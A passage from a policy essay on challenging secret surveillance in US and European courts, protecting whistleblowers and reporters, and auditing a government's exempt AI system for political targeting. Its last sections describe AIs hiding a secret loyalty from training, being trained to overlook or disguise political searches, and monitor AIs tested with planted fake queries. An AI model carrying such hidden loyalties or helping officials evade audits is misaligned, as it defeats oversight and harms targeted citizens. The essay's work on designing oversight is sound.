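The government had assured the Supreme Court that criminal defendants could challenge Section 702, since prosecutors must tell them when evidence comes from surveillance under that law. But prosecutors had never given such notice, and didn't begin to until October 2013. By then Edward Snowden had leaked an order for the phone records of Verizon's customers. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it had the proof of surveillance that the earlier plaintiffs lacked. In 2015 an appeals court held that the bulk collection of phone records was illegal.

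The European Court of Human Rights requires much less from people who challenge secret surveillance. A person may challenge a surveillance law that could affect them if their country offers no effective way to complain. If it does, they must show only that their situation puts them potentially at risk of being watched. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the court examined Britain's bulk interception on this basis and found that it violated the right to privacy. A minister rather than an independent body had approved the warrants, the applications did not describe the kinds of search terms to be used, and staff needed no prior approval to use terms linked to a particular person. The court did not forbid bulk interception itself.

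Britain also has a tribunal that accepts complaints without requiring proof and can examine the agencies' files. In 2015 it told Amnesty International that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, had kept Amnesty's emails for longer than the rules allowed. Two years earlier, Amnesty's American branch had lost a case at the US Supreme Court because the court found its fears of surveillance too speculative.

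The *Clapper* majority reasonably worried that a terrorist could use a lawsuit to learn whether the government was watching him. The British tribunal avoids this by examining the files in private and giving the same answer to people under lawful surveillance and people under none. But it relies on the agencies to be honest, and MI5 gave it false evidence in the case of agent X. The European route is also slow, as the Big Brother Watch case took almost eight years. Even so, the European approach is better for domestic opponents, because a secret political search would rarely leave them the proof that *Clapper* requires. Congress cannot abolish the standing requirement, which comes from the Constitution, but it could require an inspector to check every complaint.

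### Whistleblowers and reporters

General AI would reduce the number of people who know about an abuse, so each potential whistleblower would matter more. American law gives intelligence staff some protection if they report wrongdoing to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, but generally none if they give secrets to a newspaper. Once the president has replaced the inspectors general, staff who report lawfully may be reporting to someone he chose.

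The Office of Special Counsel protects most other federal employees from retaliation. Fortune (2025) reports that Trump dismissed its head, Hampton Dellinger, in February 2025 and that a judge ruled the dismissal unlawful on 1 March. Within days an appeals court let the dismissal take effect, and Dellinger dropped his case.

A whistleblower with classified information also needs a lawyer who is allowed to hear it. Mark Zaid, who represented the officer in the Ukraine case, lost his security clearance through a presidential order in March 2025. A judge restored it in December, and the government's appeal is largely about whether courts may review such decisions, according to Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit*.

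Career staff still have some protection from dismissal. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman ruled that the Justice Department had unlawfully dismissed Maurene Comey, a prosecutor. CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules* reports that he rejected the argument that the Constitution gives the president unrestricted power to remove her. But the ruling came 15 months after her dismissal, and an engineer with a mortgage might not be able to wait that long for back pay.

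Reporters can publish what nobody inside the government will act on, but they depend on sources. In a 2026 leak inquiry, a judge barred the government from reading data it had seized from a Washington Post reporter and had the court review it instead, according to Executive Functions. With an exempt system, investigators might be able to identify a source without the reporter's files, by comparing phone and location records with the list of people who had opened a leaked document. A law that allowed such systems should forbid using them to identify journalists' sources.

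### What an inspector would need to see

An inspector would need the original records of how the government used an exempt system. An inspector who could read only the government's summary would be little better off than the eight congressional leaders.

| Record | Abuse it could reveal | Abuse it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | An order to investigate critics | A neutral-looking rule that mostly selects opponents |
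| Queries | Searches for particular people or groups | A search that officials divided among several agencies |
| Data sources | Tax returns in a system meant for foreign defence | Files that staff copied in by hand |
| Changes to the model | Training that removed a refusal | A secret loyalty from the original training |
| Results and recipients | A list that went to a party official | What the official did with it |
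| Number of running copies | A copy that keeps no log | Machines in an undisclosed building |

The inspector should also be able to test the model by asking it to carry out a political search. If the model complied, the inspector would have found a fault before an official exploited it.

A few inspectors could go to the agency's building and read its records about residents without learning how it spies on a foreign army. This would address the objection agencies will raise, that such access endangers secrets.

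### Searching the logs for political targeting

Suppose an exempt system makes 10 million queries a year. Reading them all at a minute each would take more than 90 full-time inspectors. An AI could read them and pass on the suspicious ones. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, one inspector could check the roughly 10,000 innocent queries in a year, at ten minutes each. These false alarms would waste an inspector's time, which is less harmful than sending police to an innocent person's door, as a false alarm in a search for dissidents can do.

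An inspector who only reads queries would miss an incumbent who hides his motive behind a neutral rule, so the inspector should also examine whom the system selects. Suppose it chooses 10,000 taxpayers for audit, and 2% of all taxpayers are opposition donors. A politically neutral choice would include about 200 opposition donors, with a standard deviation (the typical size of chance variation) of √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14. If the system chose 400, chance could not plausibly explain it. The reason might still be innocent, since donors tend to be richer and have more complicated returns, so the inspector should compare opposition donors with governing-party donors who have similar incomes.

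This test is poor at catching a small campaign. If officials added 20 prominent donors, the total would be about 220, and chance alone would produce a figure that high about one year in 12. The instructions would be better evidence, because someone would have had to name or describe those 20 people in them. An inspector therefore needs both methods.

The comparison also requires data on people's politics, which an incumbent could misuse. Public donation records would often be enough. If the inspector needed more, a separate body could match the names and give the inspector only the totals.

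A ban that exempts only the government might also force inspectors to use a general AI from the agency they are inspecting, and officials could have trained it to overlook certain searches. Tool AI that sorts log entries would be legal and might find the obvious cases, but it could miss searches that a general AI had disguised. The law could give inspectors a general AI from a different developer, for this purpose alone, and they could test it by planting fake political searches in the log.
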